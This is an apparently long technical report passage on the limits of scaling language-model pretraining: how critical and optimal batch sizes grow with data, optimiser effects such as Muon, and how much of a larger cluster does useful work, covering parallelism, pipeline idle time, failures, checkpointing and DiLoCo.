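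The training algorithm also affected how far perfect scaling extended. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, it ended at a batch size of 16 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters along the estimated gradient, and at 256 with momentum, which also carries over part of the previous moves. The two methods did equally well at small batch sizes. The formula for the noise scale has no term for the optimiser, so on its own it does not explain this sixteenfold difference.

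Optimisers can therefore raise the limit, but they complicate the comparison of batch sizes. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, 2026) found that the best optimiser for pretraining language models changes with the batch size, even after extensive tuning. The learning rate may also need to change with the batch size, and Shallue and colleagues found no simple rule for adjusting it that worked on all workloads. But *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), which tuned the team's own language models, found that scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size needed only a small correction.

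Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence that large batches necessarily produce worse models, a common worry. They traced much of the earlier disagreement to poor tuning and unequal training budgets. Large batches did sometimes need extra measures against overfitting. For example, an ImageNet model could not reach its target error with batches above 16,384 until the team softened the training labels so that the model was not pushed towards complete certainty.

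### Why the noise scale can mislead

The derivation assumes plain SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The derivation also assumes that every step has the best possible size and that the best immediate step is best for the whole run. The simplified noise scale further assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, an assumption that McCandlish and colleagues called unrealistic.

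A model with two parameters shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose the gradient is 1 in both directions, with curvature 100 in the first and 1 in the second. If the noise variance is 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, the simplified noise scale is 101/2, or about 50. The full noise scale is (100 × 1 + 1 × 100)/101, or about 2. Swapping the two variances leaves the simplified value at about 50 but raises the full value to about 99. The simplified form can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the noise is mostly in the sharply curved directions.

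Some evidence from language models suggests that the sharpest directions matter a great deal. Dang increased the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining, which left the model with a higher loss than small-batch training did. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped.

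Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) posed the most serious challenge to the noise scale in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They estimated the limit directly for OLMo, a family of open language models, by continuing training from saved checkpoints at several batch sizes. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below this estimate for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend during training. They concluded that developers cannot rely on the noise scale to choose a batch size.

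Part of this gap may come from how the limit is defined. Merrill and colleagues looked for the largest batch whose loss recovered to nearly the same level after a fixed amount of extra training. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, argue that this is closer to the largest batch that does not break training, which is usually above the critical batch size. In their own experiments, they followed a stricter definition that allows only 20% overhead. On the original curve, a run at a fifth of the critical batch size already needs 20% more data than the minimum, so the choice of threshold alone can move the limit about fivefold.

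Aach and colleagues made 433 training runs with models of 11 million to 1 billion parameters. The noise scale followed the general trend of the critical batch size, but underestimated it for models that generate text or images and overestimated it for image classifiers. The error for text models was much smaller than Merrill and colleagues had found. The direction of the error stayed the same when Aach and colleagues changed the threshold, although most of the error for classifiers disappeared at the original threshold. In 2018, the noise scale had also been too low for the autoencoders tested and too high for the image classifiers. Aach and colleagues suggest that unequal curvature may be the cause, and note that very uneven word frequencies are known to produce it in language models.

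For forecasts, the direction of the noise scale's error matters more than its size. In 2018, OpenAI used the noise scale to argue that training would become easier to parallelise. If the noise scale underestimates how large a batch language models can use, that error gives no reason to expect training to reach the limits of parallelism sooner.

### Which part of the curve survives

Researchers can fit Smin and Emin directly to training runs, so the trade-off curve does not depend on an accurate noise scale. Recent work on language models supports the curve for large batches but not for small ones.

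The original curve implies that the smallest batch always needs the least data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) points out that this conflicts with experiments using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in which the best batch size for a fixed amount of data is well above one and grows with the amount of data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in runs that keep the learning rate constant for most of training, as many developers now do. Small batches needed less data than larger ones to reach a high loss, but more to reach a low loss.

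Zhou and colleagues fitted their curves using the same learning rate at every batch size, so poor tuning at small batch sizes could explain some of this reversal, but probably not all of it. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that generate text by refining many tokens at once, found a minimum batch size for reaching a given loss even when the learning rate was tuned. Below the most data-efficient batch size, a larger batch saves both time and compute, which the original theory did not allow for.

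At large batch sizes, the newer results agree with the old curve. The diffusion study found that the combinations of batch size and step count that reach the same loss follow a hyperbola with a minimum number of steps. Zhou and colleagues' proposed formula also has such a minimum. Schaipp modeled the loss as a sum of separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps, and fitted this model to 246 results from language-model training. A larger batch shrinks only the batch-size term, so if a run has too few steps, no batch size can bring it to the target loss.

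## Does the useful batch size grow fast enough to keep up with larger runs?

The number of optimiser steps in a run is the amount of training data divided by the batch size, so

wall-clock time = (training data / batch size) × time per step

If the deadline and the time per step stay fixed, training on ten times the data requires a batch ten times larger. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that data and model size should grow in equal proportion, a developer with 100 times the compute would use ten times the data. The critical batch size would have to grow in proportion to the data for larger runs to finish in the same time without wasting data, but in measurements so far it grows much more slowly.

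### The critical batch size follows the data

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained Transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more data than a small batch to reach the same loss. This is awkward to measure because developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule fixed in advance, which requires knowing how many steps a run will take, and nobody knows that beforehand for each batch size. The team instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the model's parameters, so each run could continue until it reached the target loss.

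When model and data grew together, the critical batch size grew roughly as the model size to the power 0.47. According to the fit, it rose from about 750 sequences of 512 tokens to about 2,600 as model size increased 14-fold. The team then held the data at 3.07 billion tokens and enlarged only the model. The exponent fell to 0.087, so the same 14-fold increase in size raised the critical batch size by only about 26%. When they kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data, the critical batch size rose about as much as in the first experiment. The data therefore accounts for nearly all of the growth. Quadrupling a model's size by adding layers had the same effect on the critical batch size as quadrupling it by adding width.

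Zhang and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons for both results. As a network gets wider, its training approaches a fixed limit, so beyond some width the critical batch size stops changing. For the effect of data, they analysed a much simpler problem, linear regression with SGD, and proved that its critical batch size either stays constant or grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below one.

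In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras found nearly the same exponent using a different method. They trained models at several batch sizes on several amounts of data and fitted a separate loss curve for each batch size. They used these curves to estimate how much data each batch size needs to reach a given loss, then fitted the trade-off curve of McCandlish and colleagues to those estimates. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero at every step. The best weight decay rose in proportion to the batch size, so an experiment that keeps it fixed puts large batches at a disadvantage.

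Their fit to small runs gave an exponent of 0.462, and a fit that included the larger runs gave about 0.5. Model size again made no difference. The two teams used different definitions of the critical batch size, different learning-rate schedules and different data, which makes their agreement more convincing. Neither team trained a model larger than a few billion parameters.

Bergsma and colleagues also explained why earlier researchers found different laws. Kaplan and colleagues tied the critical batch size to the loss, and the Chinese company DeepSeek tied the best batch size to training compute. Both relationships fit the new results only when either the model size or the ratio of data to parameters stays the same.

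### The gap in numbers

With an exponent of 0.47, ten times the data raises the critical batch size about threefold. If the batch size grows by the same factor, the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps and takes proportionally longer unless each step gets faster.

A developer can instead keep the number of steps fixed by using extra data. The table shows this for a run that starts at a fifth of its critical batch size, where the trade-off curve gives an overhead of 20%. Its figures are based on a critical batch size that grows as the square root of the data.

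| Minimum data needed | Critical batch size | Batch that keeps the number of steps fixed | Data above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 20% |
| 3.2× | 1.8× | 3.7× | 42% |
| 10× | 3.2× | 18× | 111% |
| 30× | 5.5× | 287× | 1,048% |
| 36× or more | 6× or more | none | – |

At 36 times the data, the minimum number of steps has grown sixfold and equals the number that the original run took. From then on, no batch size is large enough to meet the deadline unless each step takes less time. If model and data grow equally, this happens after compute has grown about 1,300-fold. A run that starts further below its critical batch size can grow more before reaching this limit. For example, starting at a tenth of the critical batch size would allow up to 121 times the data.

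If data grows as the square root of compute and the critical batch size grows as the square root of data, the number of training steps grows as the fourth root of compute. A billionfold increase in compute then requires about 180 times as many steps. The early fits by Kaplan and colleagues implied that the number of steps would less than double for the same increase.

Training a smaller model on more data can ease the problem. The smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one with less work per step, and the extra data raises the critical batch size. In tests by Bergsma and colleagues with large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter did better for their time and compute than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The comparison assumes that the time per step is proportional to the model's size. If chips could do all the work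 on a token at once, a larger model would take no longer per step, and large models trained on little data would be the fastest choice. Real systems fall between these two cases because the layers still have to run in order.

### How the limit changes during a run

The laws above give one critical batch size for a whole run. Merrill and colleagues used saved checkpoints of OLMo to estimate how it changes during training. In their method, called branched training, they made copies of a checkpoint and trained each on another 2 billion tokens with a different batch size. When they made the batch k times larger, they multiplied the learning rate by √k. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one up to which the loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

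Branched training takes far less computation than doing a full run at each batch size. It assumes that a copy that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later. A longer window might give higher estimates, because large batches would have more time to recover.

For both OLMo models, the limit started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. A large fixed batch is therefore wasteful mainly at the start. To reduce this waste, the team tested batch warm-up on the 1-billion-parameter model, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Pretraining ended at 608 billion tokens and was followed by a final stage of 50 billion.

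| Batch size in documents | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after the final stage | Final loss on question-answering tasks (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.606 | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 | 1.019 |

Batch-size warm-up took 43% fewer steps than the small batch and reached a slightly lower training loss than either fixed batch size, but the small batch did best on the question-answering tasks. All the differences were small. Even the run that used the large batch from the start ended only slightly worse, with a quarter as many steps as the small batch.

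Warm-up lets a run reach the plateau safely but doesn't raise the plateau. If the plateau persisted in much longer runs, the critical batch size averaged over a run would eventually stop growing, which would be worse for parallelism than the square-root law. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their measurements fit that law. Zhou and colleagues saw no such plateau in a related quantity, the batch size that needs the least data. In their models of up to 1 billion parameters, it kept rising as the loss fell.

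*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives the best way to vary the batch size within a run, given a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of data. The best batch schedule depends only on the shape of the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate stays constant for 90% of the run and then falls steadily to zero, the batch should start at about half its average size and end at 2.3 times the average. If the learning rate falls steadily from the beginning, a constant batch is best. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, such schedules made training 6–15% more compute-efficient, but the advantage shrank as the average batch grew.

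### The optimal batch size

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, however long training takes. The critical batch size is usually larger, because it marks how far a developer can go beyond the optimum to save time before the extra data becomes too expensive. Unlike the original trade-off curve, Schaipp's formula allows an optimal batch larger than a single example:

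loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens, K the number of steps, and the other letters are constants. For a fixed amount of data D, the number of steps is D/M. A larger batch therefore shrinks the third term but increases the fourth, and the loss is lowest where the two effects balance:

optimal batch size = (βB / γC)^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ))

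With the fitted constants, this is 0.667 × D^0.566, which doesn't depend on model size. For 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a batch of about 5 million tokens. The law that Zhang and colleagues found for their 302-million-parameter model gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for the same amount of data.

| Quantity | Exponent of the data | Growth for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
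| Batch needed for a fixed number of steps | 1 | 10× |
| Critical batch size, Zhang and colleagues | 0.47 | 3.0× |
| Critical batch size, Bergsma and colleagues | 0.46 | 2.9× |
| Optimal batch size, Bergsma and colleagues | 0.38 | 2.4× |
| Optimal batch size, Schaipp | 0.57 | 3.7× |

Estimates of the optimal batch size disagree more than estimates of the critical batch size. Schaipp also converted DeepSeek's older law to this form and got an exponent of 0.69. Even with that exponent, ten times the data would raise the optimal batch size less than fivefold. Small errors in the batch size matter little, since batch sizes within an about fourfold range waste at most 5% of the compute.

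The formula can be fitted with relatively few training runs because it can use runs with poorly chosen batch sizes. Fitting it to 68 results, with two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, gave almost the same law as fitting it to all 246. The formula is less reliable on the effect of model size. The fitted value of E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, was about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. A second set of training runs gave a similar law for the batch size but quite different constants for the model.

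### What the Muon optimiser changes

All these laws come from runs with Adam or AdamW, which adjust the step for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of that matrix's gradient and evens out the average's singular values, which measure how strongly the update acts in different directions. This prevents a few directions from dominating the step.

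*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW on models with up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. This advantage held at large batch sizes, where both optimisers use data less efficiently, and in some tests it grew with batch size.

Muon raises the critical batch size only if its advantage grows with batch size. If it saves 12% of the tokens at every batch size, it also saves 12% of the steps, but the critical batch size doesn't change. Essential AI found that the advantage grew mainly at higher losses and was at least constant at lower losses. A constant saving of 10–15% is useful but small next to the 3.4-fold increase in steps that comes with ten times the data.

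A larger test suggests a bigger gain. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, trained on 1 trillion tokens. With Muon at twice the batch size, the model reached a lower loss than with AdamW, and the loss had no sudden jumps. But the test compares only two batch sizes, so it can't show how the critical batch size grows with the data. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's lead over AdamW narrowed at the largest batches in a test with a 320-million-parameter model.

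A lower pretraining loss may also not lead to a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning, a later round of training on more specific data. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

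### Batch sizes in large runs

Developers have raised their batch sizes faster than the square-root law implies. The table compares the law from the 302-million-parameter model with published settings that Li, Bu and Xu collected.

| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch, in tokens | Critical batch size by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 million | 5.7 million |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 3 million | 12 million |
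| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 36 million |

Between GPT-3 and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, the data grew about 52-fold and the batch 21-fold, so the number of steps rose only about 2.5-fold. Under the law, the useful batch would have grown only about sixfold. Part of the difference arises because the earlier runs used batches well below the estimated limit. Kimi K2 also used a variant of the Muon optimizer. Its developers may have accepted some waste too, since on the trade-off curve its batch would require about 37% more data than the minimum.

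The law may be wrong at this scale, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to runs with at most about 24 billion tokens, and Kimi K2 used more than 600 times as many. DeepSeek has since trained DeepSeek-V4 Pro with even larger batches, of up to 94 million tokens. These runs show that such large batches are practical, but measuring how much data they waste would require comparison runs with smaller batches.

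### When training repeats the same data

The models discussed so far saw their training text only once. But good human-written text is limited, so developers with enough compute may train on the same text many times. Min (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* with models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on a set of 1 billion tokens. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data for every batch size.

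The best batch was about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens for all three model sizes, whereas public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences. For the largest model, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 cut the loss on unseen text from 3.124 to 2.977. The larger batch eventually overfitted, fitting the training text better but doing worse on new text. The noise in small batches probably makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. A batch of 16 sequences was too small, as the extra steps again improved the fit to the training text but not the predictions on new text.

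Min then changed the recipe to reduce overfitting in other ways, such as cutting the text into new sequences on each pass. This raised the best batch size for the two smaller models to 128 sequences, still far smaller than usual. Attempts to get the benefits of small batches while training with large ones mostly failed. The most promising method let groups of chips train separately for 32 steps before combining their results. It improved accuracy on test questions but did not consistently lower the loss.

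More chips can make the result worse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a large batch on 64 GPUs when there was time for 8,000 steps, but with time for 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on only 16 GPUs gave a lower loss. Using all the available chips to enlarge the batch is a good choice only when the deadline is short.

To show what this could mean for a large model, Min extrapolated to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens:

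- The fitted formulas give 214 passes over the data and a batch of 1,536 sequences, or 6.3 million tokens.
- The model would process about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ tokens in 340 million steps.
- At 2.1 seconds per step, training on 6,144 H100 GPUs would take 22.6 years.

The total is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 100,000 of the same chips could share that work with no loss of efficiency, they would finish in about 17 months, so most of the delay comes from having to run the steps in sequence. Splitting the model across more chips could shorten each step. In Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, eight times as many chips made each step 3.75 times faster, and adding more brought no further gain. At that speed the run would still take about six years on about 49,000 chips.

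Min warns that this is an extreme extrapolation and that the numbers are illustrative. The model is about 47 times larger than any in the experiments, and the data set is more than 3,000 times larger. The batch size formula is based on only twelve observations and fits them loosely. All the experiments used AdamW, and none used a mixture-of-experts model, which Min expects could change the conclusions.

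## How much of a larger cluster becomes useful computation?

A larger batch provides work for more chips in each optimiser step, but the chips also have to exchange results, wait for one another and restart after failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a language model with 405 billion parameters, shows how much these delays can slow training. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, training ran about 1.86 times faster. The 16,384 chips did useful work at 41% of their peak speed.

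### Four ways to split the work

Basic data parallelism puts a complete copy of the model on every chip, but large models don't fit on one chip. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam and 32-bit numbers: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of 14 of the chips that Meta used. Developers combine data parallelism with methods that split the model itself across chips.

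In data parallelism, the chips combine their gradients with an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the sum of all the gradients. One common version arranges D chips in a ring:

1. Each chip cuts its gradient into D pieces.
2. In every round, each chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that piece. After D − 1 rounds, each chip holds the complete sum for one piece.
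3. The chips pass the completed pieces around the ring for another D − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them.

In a cluster of D chips, each chip sends 2(D − 1)/D times the size of the gradient, which is 1.5 times for four chips and almost twice for a thousand. The data each chip sends therefore hardly grows with the cluster, but the number of rounds rises from 6 to 1,998, and each round has a minimum delay. Tree-shaped versions need fewer rounds.

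The amount of data can also be a problem. With 16-bit numbers, the gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so each chip would send about 280 gigabytes. This takes 5.6 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, the speed of Meta's network, which is longer than the 4.2 seconds for the whole step in the 1,000-chip example from the first section. The chips can avoid part of the delay by sending the gradients of the upper layers while they still work on the lower ones. If eight chips split the model, each sends only an eighth of the gradient, which takes 0.7 seconds.

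A variant called sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only part of the parameters, gradients and optimiser data on each chip. The chips collect the missing parameters of each layer when they need them. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, found that this step scales worse than all-reduce because the software they tested could do it only by passing data around a ring of chips.

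Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up one term per column, so two chips can each take half the columns and then add their partial sums with an all-reduce. The next operation needs the full result, so the chips have to wait in every layer. This works well only over very fast links, which in Meta's servers connected eight chips. Fernandez and colleagues saw much more waiting when the chips splitting a layer were spread over several servers.

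Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a block of consecutive layers called a stage. Neighbouring stages exchange only the outputs of the last layer in a block and the gradients that come back. This is little enough data to travel over slower links, but later stages are idle until they receive outputs from earlier ones.

Expert parallelism splits the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model across chips. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's vector travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back, and a chip with a popular expert can delay the others. Even with the experts split up, the chips have to store and update all of them, while the useful computation depends only on the few that each token uses.

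Tao and colleagues, who built training software for such models at the Allen Institute for AI, mostly keep each group of experts within one eight-chip server. In one test, token traffic still took about 15% of the running time. To avoid waiting for these transfers, they split the batch in two and calculated on one half while the other was in transit. Eliminating all the waiting would have made training up to 17% faster, but the gain was 1%, because transfers and calculations needed the same parts of the chip and the smaller batches ran less efficiently.

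For Llama 3, Meta used eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the pipeline, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. It kept tensor parallelism inside the servers and ran data parallelism across the wider network, because data parallelism is the least sensitive to delay.

### Idle time in a pipeline

To keep several stages busy at once, developers cut each pipeline's share of the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits p − 1 time slots for its first microbatch and then works for m slots. Every stage works for m of the p − 1 + m slots, and the same holds for the backward pass, so

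idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, the chips are idle for 15/79, or 19%, of the time. Using more microbatches reduces this share, but at a fixed batch size it makes each microbatch smaller, and very small matrix multiplications use a chip inefficiently.

Pipeline efficiency therefore also depends on batch size. At 16,384 chips, each of Llama 3's pipelines received only 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. Feeding them in one at a time, as 16 microbatches, would leave a simple pipeline idle for 15/31, or 48%, of the time. Meta instead used an interleaved schedule, in which each chip holds several smaller blocks of layers from different depths of the model. With four blocks per chip, 16 microbatches leave the pipeline idle 19% of the time, the same as 64 would in a simple pipeline, but the chips pass data across more boundaries.

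Zero-bubble schedules go further by separating the two matrix multiplications that each layer needs in the backward pass, which ordinary schedules do together. One produces the gradient that the stage below is waiting for, so the chip does it first and passes on the result. The other produces the gradient for the layer's own parameters, which isn't needed until the optimiser step, so the chip can do it when it would otherwise be idle. To close the gaps completely, the early stages must also start the next training step while later stages finish the current one.

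In the example with 64 microbatches, the multiplication that can wait makes up a third of all the arithmetic, or about 21 microbatches' worth, which is enough to fill the 15 idle slots. But postponing it means keeping its inputs in memory, and it makes the software more complicated. Tao and colleagues decided against postponing it because their compiled code does both multiplications in one pass. DualPipe, an alternative from DeepSeek, feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends and needs twice the memory for parameters.

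### Measured utilisation

Utilisation compares the arithmetic that the model requires with what the chips could do at best:

utilisation = (FLOP required per token × tokens per second) / (chips × peak speed per chip)

The required FLOP exclude repeated work. Developers short of memory, for example, often discard intermediate results and calculate them again in the backward pass. In a test by Tao and colleagues, this lowered peak memory use by a quarter and training speed by a fifth, so utilisation fell by a fifth even though the chips were just as busy. The peak speed depends on the number format, and is higher for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones.

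| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 43% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 16,384 | 41% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion, long texts | 16,384 | 38% |
| Tao and colleagues, 1.6 billion active of 12.9 billion | 16 | 40.1% |
| Tao and colleagues, 15 billion active of 296 billion | 512 | 34.1% |
| Tao and colleagues, 58 billion active of 1.2 trillion | 512 | 38.1% |

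The ByteDance figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures. The figures from Tao and colleagues are the best rates they observed, and they assigned tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load even. When they used a trained router instead, one model with its experts spread over eight chips ran about 9% slower. The largest model in the table used 8-bit numbers for part of its work, but its utilisation is calculated against the chips' 16-bit peak, so its share of the 8-bit peak is lower.

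Utilisation can fall when newer chips are used. With the best layout for each chip, Fernandez and colleagues measured 60% on Nvidia's A100 and 41% on its successor, the H100. The H100's peak speed is more than three times as high, but the links between chips in a server are only 50% faster, so the chips spend more time waiting. Training still ran about twice as fast on the H100. Anyone who estimates training compute from the number of chips therefore can't assume that utilisation will stay the same with a new generation.

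### Falling returns from more chips

Fernandez and colleagues also tested how speed changes as a cluster grows. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism alone and gave each chip two text sequences per step, so the batch grew with the cluster, as in Gustafson's argument. Between 128 and 2,048 H100s, the speed per chip fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many chips did only ten times as much work. Because waiting chips use almost as much power as working ones, the average draw per chip fell by 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, and each token took about 50% more energy.

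Returns were lower with a fixed batch, the case Amdahl's law describes. When Fernandez and colleagues increased the number of chips sharing a batch of 32 sequences from 16 to 256, utilisation fell from 40% to under 15%, so sixteen times the chips gave less than six times the speed. Large models are trained with far larger batches, but utilisation also fell by more than 30% in tests with 512 to 2,048 chips.

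Part of the 37% loss came from the simple layout. At 2,048 chips, adding tensor parallelism made training 53% faster, because fewer chips had to collect parameters from one another. If the 53% is relative to the run that showed the 37% loss, the gain would bring the speed per chip back to about 96% of its level at 128 chips. Meta's loss of 7% per chip between 8,192 and 16,384 chips also suggests that a careful layout can avoid most of the decline. But the batch in the growing-cluster test reached 16.8 million tokens at 2,048 chips, and a developer can't keep enlarging the batch in proportion to the cluster without wasting data.

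A cluster can run at high utilisation and still waste computation. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares settings for training a 34-billion-parameter model to the same loss on 128 GPUs. The settings with the highest throughput processed 154,000 tokens a second and took 128 hours. Settings chosen for both throughput and learning per token processed only 121,000 tokens a second but finished in 88 hours, because the model needed about 39 billion tokens instead of 71 billion. Keeping a pipeline full often requires a larger batch than the model can use well, so the layout with the highest throughput doesn't always train the model fastest.

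Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, measure goodput, which is the number of examples processed per second multiplied by the progress per example. They found that as the batch grows during a run, the best layout shifts from splitting the model to data parallelism. Their system switches layouts during training and reached the target loss 4–8% sooner on average than the best fixed alternative. They tested it on at most 32 GPUs, so the gain on a large cluster could be quite different.

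### Failures

Utilisation figures usually describe a run while it is working. Large runs also stop often, because a fault in one chip can halt all the others. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, and traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and only three interruptions needed substantial work by staff. The cluster still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. At 41% utilisation, it therefore delivered at least 37% of its theoretical peak over the whole period.

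If chips fail independently, a cluster with ten times as many chips has failures ten times as often. Foreman gives the example of a server that fails once a year. A job on 16,000 such servers would fail about 44 times a day. But reliability varies a great deal between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. At that rate per chip, Llama 3's training would have stopped every half hour.

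To limit the damage, developers regularly save the state of the run, called a checkpoint, and restart from the last one. Suppose that each save stops training for s seconds, that a failure comes every M seconds and that the interval between saves is T. Saving then takes up a share s/T of the time. Each failure destroys T/2 seconds of work on average, which costs another T/2M. The total is smallest when

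T = √(2sM)

and the share of time lost is then √(2s/M). Foreman measured a stop of 23.6 seconds when saving a 20-billion-parameter model. With Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval would be about 12 minutes, and the run would lose 6.5% of its time. Saving in the background shortened the stop to 5.4 seconds, which would lower the loss to about 3%. Reloading takes about a minute per failure and adds another 0.5%.

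The share of time spent saving progress and repeating work grows with the square root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would roughly triple it. Faster saves and restarts can offset this. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance ran 9,600 GPUs for three months and spent 97% of that time on useful training, compared with Meta's figure of over 90% for Llama 3.

### DiLoCo: training with little communication

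Ordinary data parallelism is impractical over the public internet because it needs an all-reduce at every optimiser step. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that communicates far less often. Each site, or worker, trains its own copy of the model:

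1. All workers start from the same shared parameters.
2. Each worker takes many ordinary steps on its own data, usually 500, without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with.
4. The workers average these differences.
5. A second optimiser treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

With a step size of 1 and no momentum, the last step would average the copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better results with momentum.

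They tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps. The table compares ways of continuing.

| Method | Time | Compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Batch eight times larger | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight workers | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed training with a larger batch for the same number of steps, with 500 times less communication. The same data improved the model more when used in a longer sequence of steps, so DiLoCo doesn't fully replace sequential training. The comparison with the larger batch may also overstate DiLoCo's advantage, because Douillard and colleagues tuned the second optimiser but left the ordinary training settings unchanged.

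Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods more fairly in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method and trained both on the same number of tokens. DiLoCo's copies synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary data parallelism.

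| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as the model grows. Charles and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these results and predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would beat data parallelism above several billion parameters. Runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed this. But the advantage comes from the second optimiser, which also helps when there is only one copy. Splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter model's training across eight copies raised the loss by 1.5% compared with DiLoCo using one copy.

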